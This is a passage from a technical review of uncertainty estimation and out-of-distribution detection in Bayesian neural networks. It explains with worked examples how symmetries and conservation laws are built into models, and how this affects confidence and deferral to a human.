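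They also found that Bayesian networks can be good at detecting novelty even when they classify corrupted images badly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, an ensemble accepted 45% of photographs of house numbers, and the Bayesian network without ShiftMatch accepted 30%. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which are more similar to the training data, the ensemble accepted 49% and the Bayesian network 46%.

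### Does high uncertainty mean an unfamiliar input?

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference does not guarantee that a model will detect unfamiliar inputs. They measure uncertainty as the disagreement among the functions that remain plausible after training. This measure identifies unfamiliar inputs only if those functions agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere, which depends on the prior over functions.

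A model can perform inference correctly and still have uncertainty that is useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Enough data from any one region will show that $g$ is correct. The model is then no longer uncertain between the two functions anywhere, including in regions with no data.

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel behaves much better. D'Angelo and Henning show that its posterior variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the training data's density. To test whether neural networks share this property, they used the known result that a network with suitably scaled random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. The network's activation function determines the kernel. This let them compute the posterior exactly and rule out poor approximation as an explanation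 for their results.

For ReLU networks, the prior variance varies across the input space, and the kernel does not track the distance between inputs. When the training data formed two rings, uncertainty did not rise in the empty space between the rings or in the centre. Networks with a cosine activation have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and in a similar test with two clusters of points, their uncertainty was low near the data and rose away from it. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed similar patterns.

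But an RBF kernel does not work for every problem. On tasks that required telling two handwritten digits apart, RBF-like kernels had the highest accuracy but were no better than other kernels at detecting unfamiliar images. Measured pixel by pixel, some unfamiliar images were closer to the training digits than some genuine test digits were, so no length scale could separate the two groups. A useful kernel would need a measure of similarity suited to images, and choosing one again requires knowledge of the domain.

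D'Angelo and Henning also describe a trade-off in using structural knowledge. They fitted data from a periodic function with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that assumes periodicity. The periodic kernel roughly halved the mean squared error on held-out data, from 0.029 to 0.014. But its uncertainty did not grow outside the training range, so it could not identify inputs from there as unfamiliar.

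This trade-off matters for deferral only if the periodic pattern might not hold outside the training range. If the function is periodic everywhere, the confident predictions outside that range are correct and deferring is unnecessary. If the pattern stops at the edge of the data, which would fit the training data equally well, the periodic kernel makes confident errors where the RBF kernel would have given high uncertainty.

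### Why weights are a poor place to state a belief

An engineer might want a prior under which the model is unsure on unfamiliar roads. In the regression, such a prior is easy to write down because $w_2$ has a clear meaning. In a neural network, a single weight rarely does. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) point out in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that many different sets of weights produce the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the weights but not the output, and a layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million orderings. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) adds that priors on weights cannot distinguish regions full of training data from the gaps between them, and proposes priors over data instead.

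Most researchers use an independent normal prior with the same variance for every weight. Small changes to this prior can have large effects. D'Angelo and Henning fitted one network twice, once with a fixed prior variance and once with the variance divided by the layer's width. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different. Width can also matter for another reason. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that Bayesian networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs as they grew wider.

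In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better weight priors by measuring the weights of networks after ordinary training. In fully connected networks, extreme weights were more common than a normal distribution would predict. Priors with this heavy-tailed shape generally reduced classification errors but did not reliably improve uncertainty. They worsened calibration on handwritten digits, and on pictures of clothing they improved calibration but worsened novelty detection. So a prior can resemble typical trained weights and still be a poor description of what might happen away from the data.

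### Stating the prior on functions

A natural response is to put the prior on the network's outputs, which people know something about. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for Bayesian neural networks, describes one such method, FSP-Laplace. The engineer chooses a Gaussian process, such as a periodic one, and the method uses it as the prior when training the network and estimating its uncertainty. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, kept the prior on the weights but also trained the activation functions until the network's prior matched a chosen distribution over functions. They found that even a network with a single wide hidden layer could match it well.

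*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a mathematical obstacle. Many training methods penalise the posterior for departing from the prior, and measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite between a network's posterior and a typical Gaussian process prior, because the network has finitely many weights and so can produce only a small subset of all possible functions, to which the Gaussian process assigns a probability of zero.

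Engineers can avoid the problem by comparing outputs at a limited set of inputs, but then they have to choose the set. D'Angelo and Henning noted in 2021 that the methods existing at the time all required this choice. One of them, the ridgelet prior, builds a weight prior that reproduces a given Gaussian process, but only within a region fixed in advance, and inputs outside that region are the most likely to need a handover.

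Hafner and colleagues choose the inputs by adding random noise to the training data, then train the network to give a wide range of outputs at those noisy inputs. In the road example, noise on $x_2$ would create imaginary roads with a little ice. The researchers suggest that high uncertainty just beyond the data will spread outwards by itself. It did in their test on a wavy curve with data in only two bands, whereas a Bayesian network with the usual weight prior was overconfident outside the bands.

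The choice of inputs can decide whether the method works. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) trained several output layers on one shared network and rewarded them for disagreeing on chosen images. Rewarding disagreement on the training images themselves can make the model fit them badly. Unlabelled images from other collections worked better, and so did training images cut into patches and shuffled. The team argues that poorly chosen inputs explain why earlier methods of this kind often did worse than ordinary ensembles.

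*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022) makes the prior depend on the input. Each weight's prior standard deviation is a constant plus the input's distance from the nearest training example, measured in the network's last hidden layer. This distance is zero for the training data, so an engineer can add the distance term after training. The method will fail if the network represents a dangerous input much like a familiar one, as an encoder might with a cloudy town and a clear snowfield.

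Distance from the training data can also be the wrong basis for uncertainty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) shows this with a classifier that has one input and a single boundary between two classes. If the training points lie close to the boundary, the classifier also does well on distant points, which are easy, but if they lie only at the extremes, it does badly near the boundary. The paper's method learns which shifts cause errors from small random subsamples of the training data. In a simulated task where the training data lacked the middle of the range, it had the lowest calibration error of the four methods compared, with high uncertainty in the gap and low uncertainty at the edges.

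It was also the most accurate in all six tests on real images, but a tenth of the training images in those tests were of the kind that dominated the test set. Subsampling can make a rare condition common only if the training data already include it, so it could not add ice to data from a hundred dry drives.

### How much doubt to leave in a law

A prior can treat a law as probable rather than certain. In the two-feature example, the engineer could give a 95% probability to "the output does not depend on $x_2$" and a 5% probability to the original model, in which $w_2$ has variance 1. The variance at (1, 3) is then about 0.46, compared with 0.0099 if the law is treated as certain and 9.01 under the original model alone.

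Suppose a prediction counts as wrong if it is off by more than 2. That almost never happens if the law holds. If the law doesn't hold, the chance at (1, 3) is about 50%, so the overall risk is about 2.5%. This is below the 5% handover threshold from the earlier cost example, so the machine acts. If the engineer had put the doubt at 20%, the risk would have been about 10% and the machine would have handed over.

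Data from the dry drives cannot show which figure is right, because both versions of the model predict the same outputs when $x_2 = 0$. After 100 drives or a million, the probability that the law fails is still the one the engineer chose at the start.

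## How is a known law written into a model?

Single weights in a neural network rarely have a clear meaning, so engineers usually can't write a law into the network by setting weights directly. Instead, they can build the law into the form of the function, penalise violations during training, learn a prior that favours networks that satisfy the law, or correct each prediction afterwards. The choice of method affects both the prediction and its variance, and deferral depends on both.

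### Averaging over a symmetry

Suppose a car needs the same distance to stop whether it steers a given amount to the left or to the right. If $x$ is the steering input, with positive values to the right, the stopping distance is invariant under a group $G$ of two transformations: one leaves $x$ alone and the other reverses its sign. An engineer can make any function $f$ obey such a symmetry by averaging its outputs over all the transformed copies of an input:

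$$f_G(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\sigma \in G} f(\sigma(x)),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations. Transforming $x$ only reorders the terms of the sum, so the average stays the same.

Brown, Cioba and Bogunovic (2024), in *Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimisation Using Known Invariances*, do the same to the kernel of a Gaussian process:

$$k_G(x,x') = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\sigma \in G} k(\sigma(x), x').$$

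The original kernel's value must stay the same when the same transformation acts on both inputs. The RBF kernel meets this condition for reflections and rotations because they preserve distances. The averaged kernel's value then also stays the same when different transformations act on the two inputs. Replacing $x_*$ with a transformed copy therefore leaves every term in the posterior variance unchanged, so the uncertainty is the same for every copy.

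With 100 observations at $x = 3$, a noise variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the ordinary RBF kernel gives a posterior variance of almost exactly 1 at $x = -3$, as if there were no data. The averaged kernel gives 0.0098 at both 3 and −3. Averaging two nearly independent values also halves the prior variance at these points, so an engineer may need to rescale the kernel before setting a threshold. Similarly, if every member of an ensemble averages its outputs over the group, the spread of their predictions is the same at 3 and −3.

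The low variance at −3 prevents a pointless handover on the first left turn if the symmetry is real, but the model is just as confident when a worn front tyre breaks the symmetry, even though it has seen no left turns. For approximate symmetries, Brown and colleagues describe a kernel that mixes the averaged kernel with an ordinary one in proportions $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the variance at −3 rises to 0.103, and no amount of data from right turns can bring it below 0.095. In their experiments, the fully symmetric kernel did almost as well as the mixed one on slightly asymmetric functions. But they measured how quickly a search found the function's maximum, which is a poor guide to whether the variance was right.

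An approximate symmetry can still improve accuracy. Nembé (2026), in *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation*, gives an exact condition. If $\hat C$ is an estimate, $C$ the truth and $P$ the averaging operation, averaging reduces the squared error by

$$\lVert (I-P)(\hat C - C)\rVert^2 - \lVert (I-P)C\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the asymmetric part of the estimation error, and the second is the true asymmetry. Averaging removes both. Suppose the true stopping distances are 12 metres to the left and 10 to the right, and the estimates are 14 and 9. Averaging gives 11.5 for both and cuts the total squared error from 5 to 2.5. The reduction of 2.5 is the first term, 4.5, minus the second, 2. More data would shrink the first term but not the second, so with enough data averaging would increase the error. Nembé's theorem concerns estimated covariances, but the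 algebra holds for any averaging of this kind.

Averaging a kernel over a large symmetry group takes a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues searched for good settings for 12 identical launchers that drive current in a fusion reactor. Swapping launchers doesn't change the result, so the full group has 12!, or about 479 million, orderings. The team averaged over only the 24 orderings that rearrange four blocks of three launchers. Even with this partial symmetry, the search found high-performing designs that it missed with the ordinary kernel.

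### Functions that cannot break a conservation law

Averaging works well for building symmetries into a model. For a conservation law, an engineer can have the network output a different quantity, then derive predictions from it that automatically obey the law.

Take traffic on a long road with no exits. Let $N(x,t)$ be the number of cars behind point $x$ at time $t$. The density of cars is $q = \partial N/\partial x$, and the flow past the point is $f = -\partial N/\partial t$. Then

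$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial^2 N}{\partial t\,\partial x} - \frac{\partial^2 N}{\partial x\,\partial t} = 0$$

for any smooth $N$. A network that outputs $N$ and differentiates it cannot make cars appear or vanish, whatever its weights are. The data still have to determine how the cars move. Hamiltonian networks apply a similar idea to energy, by learning an energy function and deriving the motion from it.

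Prakash and Klasky (2026), in *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*, apply a higher-dimensional version of this construction to gas flow and shallow water. They built one model in three forms: without the conservation law, with a penalty for breaking it, and with exact conservation. Exact conservation made the model more robust to sparse and noisy training data, while its accuracy and uncertainty estimates remained competitive with the other two.

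In all three forms, the model computes its uncertainty from a compressed description of each scenario, using a variance that approximates that of a Gaussian process. Exact conservation rules out some errors, but the law does not supply the distance from familiar scenarios that the model uses to detect unfamiliar ones.

Generative models, which express uncertainty through the spread of random samples, can also satisfy conservation laws exactly. *PerFlow* (2026) produces each sample by moving a random starting point along a learned velocity field. It first shifts the starting point to satisfy a linear law, then uses only velocities that preserve the law. If the law fixes a total, every sample has that total, so the total has zero variance, though the individual parts can still vary.

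### Penalising the residual

Redesigning the function takes ingenuity, and many engineers add a penalty instead. A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution $u$ of an equation $\mathcal{F}[u] = 0$. For heat in a rod, for instance, $\mathcal{F}[u] = \partial u/\partial t - k\,\partial^2 u/\partial x^2$. The residual is the value of $\mathcal{F}[u_\theta]$ for a network with weights $\theta$, which would be zero everywhere for an exact solution. A typical training loss is

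$$\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} \bigl(u_\theta(z_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{N_b}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b} \bigl(u_\theta(z_j)-g(z_j)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda_r}{N_r}\sum_{k=1}^{N_r} \bigl(\mathcal{F}[u_\theta](z_k)\bigr)^2.$$

Each $z$ is a time and place. The sums use three separate sets of points:

- $N_d$ points with measurements $y_i$;
- $N_b$ points at the edges of the region or at the starting time, where the engineer knows the value $g$;
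- $N_r$ collocation points, where the software differentiates the network and computes the residual.

Collocation points need no measurements, so the engineer can place them anywhere the equation should hold. The weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_r$ set how much the boundary values and the equation count relative to the measurements.

A penalty makes violations costly but still possible. Suppose a model predicts 3 kg of water in one cell of a grid and 4 kg in the next, and a reliable meter shows that the total is 10. Minimising

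$$(u_1-3)^2 + (u_2-4)^2 + \lambda(u_1+u_2-10)^2$$

gives 4 and 5 when $\lambda = 1$, for a total of 9. With $\lambda = 10$, the total is 9.86. It reaches 10 only in the limit of an infinite $\lambda$.

In a real network, the penalty may not even reduce the violation. Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*, added a penalty to a network that predicts a mean and a variance at each point. On the diffusion equation, the penalty cut the error in total mass only from 0.0047 to 0.0035. On the Stefan problem, which has a sharp moving front like the edge of melting ice, it increased the error from 0.013 to 0.017. The penalty acts on the equation at individual points, and small residuals at those points can add up to a noticeable gain or loss of mass. *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) raises the related objection that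 a penalty does not guarantee the geometric structure of the motion in long simulations of energy-conserving systems. Training can also fail even when the equation is correct.

Training a single network with this loss gives one function and no variance. An ensemble provides a variance, but every member has the same penalty, so the members tend to agree wherever the equation and boundary values determine the answer, even where there are no measurements. This agreement is only as trustworthy as the equation. In Hansen and colleagues' network, the penalty acted only on the mean. The log-likelihood, which is higher when predictions are accurate and their variances appropriate, fell from 2.72 to 2.40 on the diffusion equation and rose slightly, from 3.53 to 3.57, on the Stefan problem.

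A probabilistic solver can use the same kind of equation and produce a variance directly. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) treats solving the equation as Bayesian inference, combining a Gaussian process with a standard numerical method that tracks what flows between cells. In a test with hidden sources, the solver recovered their positions with uncertainty estimates, whereas a physics-informed network gave a single estimate with artefacts.

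### Learning a prior from violations

A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over weights, so a penalty could shape that distribution before the network is trained on any labelled data. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) do this in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*.

1. Write a function $\phi(h,x) \ge 0$ that measures how badly network $h$ breaks the law at input $x$. It needs no label.
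2. Start with the usual normal prior $p(w)$ on the weights. For each unlabelled input, pretend to have observed a violation of zero, with noise of standard deviation $\tau$. This multiplies the prior by $\exp(-\phi^2/2\tau^2)$, so networks that break the law become less probable.
3. Approximate the result with a normal distribution $q(w)$, chosen to maximise
$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Bigl[-\sum_i \frac{\phi(h_w,x_i)^2}{2\tau^2}\Bigr] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$
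where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Use $q$ as the prior for the labelled data, and sample networks from the posterior.

A small $\tau$ makes the law stricter, and an infinite one restores the ordinary prior.

Their physics task was to predict the next state of a simulated double pendulum from its two angles and two angular velocities. Friction makes the pendulum lose energy, so they set $\phi$ to the energy gained from the current state to the predicted one, or to zero if the predicted state had less energy. Before training on labels, networks drawn from the ordinary prior had an average violation of 134, and those drawn from the learned prior had essentially none. After training on 18,000 labelled examples, the violation was 0.0025 with the learned prior and 0.0319 with the ordinary one.

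The learned prior did not make the predictions more accurate. The average absolute error was 0.0041 with the learned prior and 0.0036 with the ordinary one, and Sam and colleagues suggest that the labelled data were already sufficient. An ensemble of networks trained with a penalty had an error of 0.00032 and a violation of 0.0043. But the reported error for a single penalised network in the same comparison was 0.186. Averaging a few networks would not normally cut the error almost 600-fold, so the ensemble's advantage is hard to trust.

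Sam and colleagues reported no measure of calibration, on or off distribution. Another of their tasks included a shift, in which each handwritten digit had a background patch linked to different labels in training and testing. The prior discouraged networks from using the background, and accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%, but that does not show whether the networks' confidence was appropriate.

The variance is also a concern because, to save computation, $q$ learns its spread along only a few directions in weight space (10 or 20 for the pendulum) and has a small fixed variance in all the others. A direction that neither the data nor the energy rule constrains could therefore end up with a narrow prior, and the model would then be confident far from its data, as with $w_2$ on the icy road. Step 2 also checks the law only at the unlabelled inputs, so the prior might not favour predictions that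 obey it elsewhere.

### Correcting the finished prediction

The last approach leaves training alone. Hansen and colleagues call their version ProbConserv. Any model that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ can supply the prediction, and the law takes the form

$$b = Gu + \sigma_G\,\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ contains the true values, $G$ adds up the conserved quantity, $b$ is the known total, and $\epsilon$ is noise with variance 1. For mass in a pipe, $b$ is the initial mass plus the inflow minus the outflow, so someone has to know those flows. Setting $\sigma_G$ to zero makes the law exact. The corrected mean and covariance are

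$$\tilde\mu = \mu - \Sigma G^\top(\sigma_G^2 I + G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(G\mu - b),$$

$$\tilde\Sigma = \Sigma - \Sigma G^\top(\sigma_G^2 I + G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}G\Sigma.$$

This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the law as one more observation.

Return to the two cells with means 3 and 4, and suppose their errors are independent with variances 1 and 4. Here $G = (1, 1)$ and $b = 10$, and the law is exact. The predicted total is 7, which is 3 too low, and its variance is $1 + 4 = 5$. The first cell accounts for a fifth of that variance and so receives a fifth of the missing 3 kg. The second receives the other four fifths:

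$$\tilde\mu_1 = 3 + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 3 = 3.6, \qquad \tilde\mu_2 = 4 + \tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 3 = 6.4.$$

The new covariance matrix is

$$\tilde\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4\\ 4 & 16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both variances are now 0.8. The covariance of −0.8 means that any extra water in one cell must be missing from the other, and the variance of the total is $0.8 + 0.8 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0$.

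Most of the correction went to the cell with the larger predicted variance, which makes sense only if that cell's prediction was also the less accurate one. Suppose the true values are 3.5 and 6.5, so the corrected means are each off by 0.1. If the model had swapped the variances, giving 4 to the first cell and 1 to the second, the corrected means would be 5.4 and 4.6. Each would be off by 1.9, or about 2.1 standard deviations, although the total would still be exactly 10. The squared error over both cells would rise from 6.5 to 7.2, so applying the true law would have made the prediction worse. For this reason, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, first looked for variances that track the errors on unfamiliar inputs and then applied the correction.

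Hansen and colleagues prove that if the law is true, a strict enough correction raises the log-likelihood, whatever the original mean and covariance. The theorem measures errors relative to the model's own variances, so it doesn't guarantee smaller errors in physical units such as kilograms. On the sharpest version of the porous medium equation they tested, the log-likelihood rose from 3.81 to 3.83, but the mean squared error rose by about a third. On the Stefan problem, the correction cut the squared error by almost two thirds and centred the predicted position of the front on the true one. In these tests, the equations' parameters stayed within the training range.

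A simpler correction shifts every cell equally, which gives 4.5 and 5.5 in the example. If the covariance goes through the same shift, both variances become 1.25. The first cell becomes less certain than before because its corrected value now depends partly on the second cell's less certain prediction. In *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of shift. They also applied the correction during training, so that the network learns to make predictions that are good after correction. The table shows their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), in thousandths. CRPS penalises distributions that are far from the true value or needlessly wide, so lower is better.

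| Method | Heat | Porous medium | Advection | Stefan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.40 | 2.02 | 3.98 | 9.51 |
| Penalty | 0.35 | 2.07 | 3.96 | 9.88 |
| Variance-weighted correction, after training | 0.39 | 2.03 | 3.88 | 7.85 |
| Variance-weighted correction, in training | 0.30 | 2.01 | 4.19 | 7.52 |
| Equal shift, in training | 0.27 | 1.80 | 2.94 | 14.15 |

The equal shift did best on three equations, but on the Stefan problem it was much worse than using no law. The solution there has a sharp front where most of the uncertainty lies, and an equal shift also moves points that were already right. Both corrections in training conserved mass exactly, so exact conservation does not by itself ensure good uncertainty. Training took about twice as long with the correction.

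### Approximate and nonlinear laws

Raising $\sigma_G$ loosens the law. With $\sigma_G = 1$, the two cells get means of 3.5 and 6, and their total has a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 0.83. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) learns such a tolerance for each law from data. Compared with an ordinary Bayesian network, its model reduced the typical violation of a heat balance more than 10,000-fold and that of Kirchhoff's voltage law, which relates the voltages around a circuit, more than 100-fold. The learned tolerance left the voltage law noticeably looser. Epistemic variance fell by about 8% and aleatoric variance by about 6%, while coverage stayed at 0.99. But a tolerance learned under one set of conditions, such as dry roads, can't show how well the law will fit under another, such as ice.

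Nonlinear laws are a further difficulty because the states that satisfy them form a curved surface, rather than the flat one that a linear law gives. Utkarsh and colleagues find the corrected mean with an iterative solver and approximate the covariance by treating the surface as flat nearby. Moving each random sample to the nearest point that satisfies the law is not equivalent to Bayesian updating either. *The Right Measure for Physics-Constrained Generation* (2026) shows in a two-dimensional example that this puts too much probability on the flat parts of a curve and too little on the steep parts. The spread of the samples therefore misstates the uncertainty, even though every sample satisfies the law.

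### When the correction is large

The formula for $\tilde\Sigma$ contains neither the known total nor the predicted one, so the correction reduces the variances by the same amount however far apart the two totals are. The original model predicted a total of 7 kg with a standard deviation of 2.2 kg. If the meter had read 100 kg instead of 10, the reading would be more than 40 standard deviations from that prediction, and the model, the meter or the law would have to be badly wrong. The corrected means would be 21.6 and 78.4, but both variances would still be 0.8.

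Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, address this directly. Their system extracts rules from scientific literature, such as limits on a material's energy, and keeps those that fit the training data. A Bayesian network makes a prediction, and a further layer moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the rules. The system then adds a term to the variance:

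$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \text{corrected} - \text{original}\rVert^2.$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, an equal shift of the two cells adds 2.25 to the variance if the total is 10 and about 2,160 if it is 100. A machine that used this variance to decide when to hand over would do so when the total is 100. The added term is zero for any prediction that satisfies the rules, even if the prediction is wrong.

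On a database of 146,000 materials, Alam and colleagues' system had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.068 for an ordinary Bayesian network and 0.072 for an ensemble. Without the extra variance term, its ECE was 0.052. The improvement isn't all due to the law, because the system was also trained directly to reduce calibration error, and without that part of the training its ECE was 0.058. The method with the worst ECE, 0.094, satisfied the rules in every prediction and took its uncertainty from an ensemble. Alam and colleagues also plot an advantage on materials unlike those in training, but they give no figures for it.

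### Choosing between the approaches

Some of these approaches are equivalent in simple models. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) proves that for a linear model with normal noise, three ways of imposing an exact linear law give the same posterior: restricting the prior to weights that obey the law, treating the law as a noise-free observation, and adding it as a constraint when fitting the weights. If the loss divides each cell's squared error by that cell's variance, a penalty with weight $1/\sigma_G^2$ gives the same means as ProbConserv but not the same covariance. These equivalences fail for neural networks because the networks are nonlinear and their posteriors are approximate.

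| Approach | Does the law hold exactly? | Main cost | Allowing for an approximate law | Relaxing it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it into the function | Yes | One evaluation per transformation, or a special design | Mix in a part that ignores the law | Refit or redesign the model |
| Penalise the residual | No | Derivatives at every collocation point | Lower $\lambda_r$ | Retrain |
| Learn a prior | No | An extra round of training on unlabelled inputs | Raise $\tau$ | Relearn the prior and sample again |
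| Correct the prediction | Yes, for a linear law with $\sigma_G = 0$ | A matrix calculation per prediction | Raise $\sigma_G$ | Rerun the formula |

An engineer who is sure of a symmetry has good reason to build it into the model, which then needs no data from the transformed inputs. If a law might fail in use, applying it as a correction after training is safer because the original prediction is kept. In the two-cell example, the machine can still compare the predicted total of 7 with the meter's 100. A model with the total built in would have produced 100 from the start, so there would be no mismatch to detect.

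## What happens to confidence when the encoded law does not hold?

A model with a built-in law follows it everywhere, even where the law is false. Whether the model's confidence falls in those cases depends largely on whether the training data included any of them. The clearest examples are symmetries, for which there are exact results.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases. Take an input $x$ that occurs in the data, and let $f(x)$ be its true label. Suppose a classifier is invariant under a transformation $g$, so it must give $x$ and $gx$ the same label.

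- The symmetry is correct at $x$ if $gx$ also occurs and has the same label, $f(gx) = f(x)$.
- It is incorrect if $gx$ also occurs but has a different label.
- It is extrinsic if $gx$ never occurs.

Turning digits upside down produces all three. A 0 is still a 0, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape that isn't in the collection. (For an equivariant model, the condition for a correct symmetry is $f(gx) = g f(x)$.)

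An incorrect symmetry limits accuracy on familiar data, but an extrinsic one can raise it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) gave networks two pictures of three ducks and asked how far the ducks had turned, in steps of 45 degrees. In one version, the camera viewed the ducks from an angle, so rotating a whole picture produced one that never occurred in the data. Networks with this extrinsic symmetry still beat ordinary networks, especially when training data were scarce. In another version, the direction of the correct answer flipped whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, which made the symmetry incorrect. No invariant network could then exceed 62.5% accuracy, because it could get at most half of the cases right other than turns of 0 and 180 degrees. Those turns, a quarter of all cases,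 are the same in both directions.

Extrinsic symmetries can also reduce performance. In one task from the 2023 paper, a robot had to push one object to the left and another to the right, and the two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey. A controller with left-right symmetry built in succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for one without it.

These definitions assume that the same inputs occur in training and in use. Under a distribution shift, $gx$ may appear, making the extrinsic symmetry correct or incorrect depending on the label of $gx$. The training data can't show which, because they don't contain $gx$. Higher accuracy on familiar data, as in the duck example, doesn't show that the symmetry will hold on the new inputs either.

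### Two mirror-image signs

Suppose a car has to read two road signs that are mirror images of each other. "Keep right" makes up 70% of the signs and "keep left" the other 30%. A classifier that is invariant under reflection must give both signs the same probability $q$ of meaning "keep right".

Wang and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier does best by giving each set of transformed copies its most common label. Here that is "keep right", so accuracy can't exceed 70%. But the classifier can still be well calibrated. Ordinary training on both signs minimises

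$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The classifier then reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. With the earlier 5% threshold, the car would hand over at every sign. That is safe but wasteful, since an ordinary classifier could learn to read both.

Suppose the training data contain only "keep right" signs. The loss becomes $-\ln q$, which pushes $q$ towards 1. The classifier then labels every "keep left" sign as "keep right" with nearly 100% confidence. Neither temperature scaling nor an ensemble with the same symmetry would help, since both would treat the two signs identically.

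The classifier would also be slow to learn from its mistakes. Suppose it started with 1,000 "keep right" signs and the engineer retrained it after each "keep left" sign. After $n$ "keep left" signs, $q$ would be $1000/(1000+n)$, so the estimated risk would first exceed 5% at $n = 53$. By then the car would have misread 53 signs, and it would from then on hand over at "keep right" signs as well.

Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy limit on printed digits, using a network invariant under the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Its predicted limit was 90%, assuming it can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. It scored 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network, and classified 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines correctly. They suspect it exceeded the limit because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts.

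### Does a wrong symmetry have to harm calibration?

Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, extended this theory from accuracy to calibration. They group inputs by the confidence $p$ that the model reports and apply the accuracy limit within each group. If an invariant classifier has an incorrect symmetry at every confidence level, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \frac12 + \int_0^1 r(p)\,\Bigl|\frac12 - p\Bigr|\,dp - k\int_{P_2} r(p)\,dp.$$

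Here $r(p)$ describes how often the model reports each confidence level, and $P_2$ contains the levels at which it is right at least half the time. For each set of transformed copies, some share of the data must be misclassified, and $k$ is the smallest nonzero share.

For the road signs, $k = 0.3$. If the classifier reports 100% confidence on both signs when both are in use, the bound is 0.7 and the actual ECE is 0.3. If it reports 70%, the bound is 0.4 and the actual ECE is zero. The bound also falls as the symmetry forces more errors, because a model that can't be very accurate also can't be badly underconfident.

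There is a lower bound too. If the model's accuracy is at least $m$ at every confidence level, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \int_0^m r(p)\,(m-p)\,dp.$$

This bound counts only confidence levels below $m$, so it measures underconfidence and can't detect overconfidence, which is more dangerous. In one of the paper's worked examples, it is about 0.001. These bounds don't rule out good calibration, as the classifier that reports 70% shows, although Berman and colleagues conclude that calibration is "provably worse" when a symmetry is violated.

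Numerical predictions behave similarly. Take the earlier car, whose true stopping distance is 12 metres when turning left and 10 when turning right. If both directions are equally common in training, the best invariant prediction is 11 metres for both, with a squared error of 1, so a model that reports a variance of 1 is well calibrated on average. If the model trains only on right turns, it may predict 10 metres for both with a variance of 0.01, which puts it off by 20 standard deviations on a left turn. Berman and colleagues' upper bound for this kind of calibration error grows without limit as the reported variance shrinks.

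Their first experiment used points on spirals at two heights and compared an ordinary network with an invariant one that ignored height. Where the symmetry was incorrect, points at the same place on the two levels had opposite labels. When most of the data were of this kind, the invariant network's accuracy was below about 70% and its ECE reached 25%, while the ordinary network's results stayed roughly flat. The invariant network could have been well calibrated if its predicted probabilities had matched the label frequencies among points it couldn't tell apart, but training did not achieve this.

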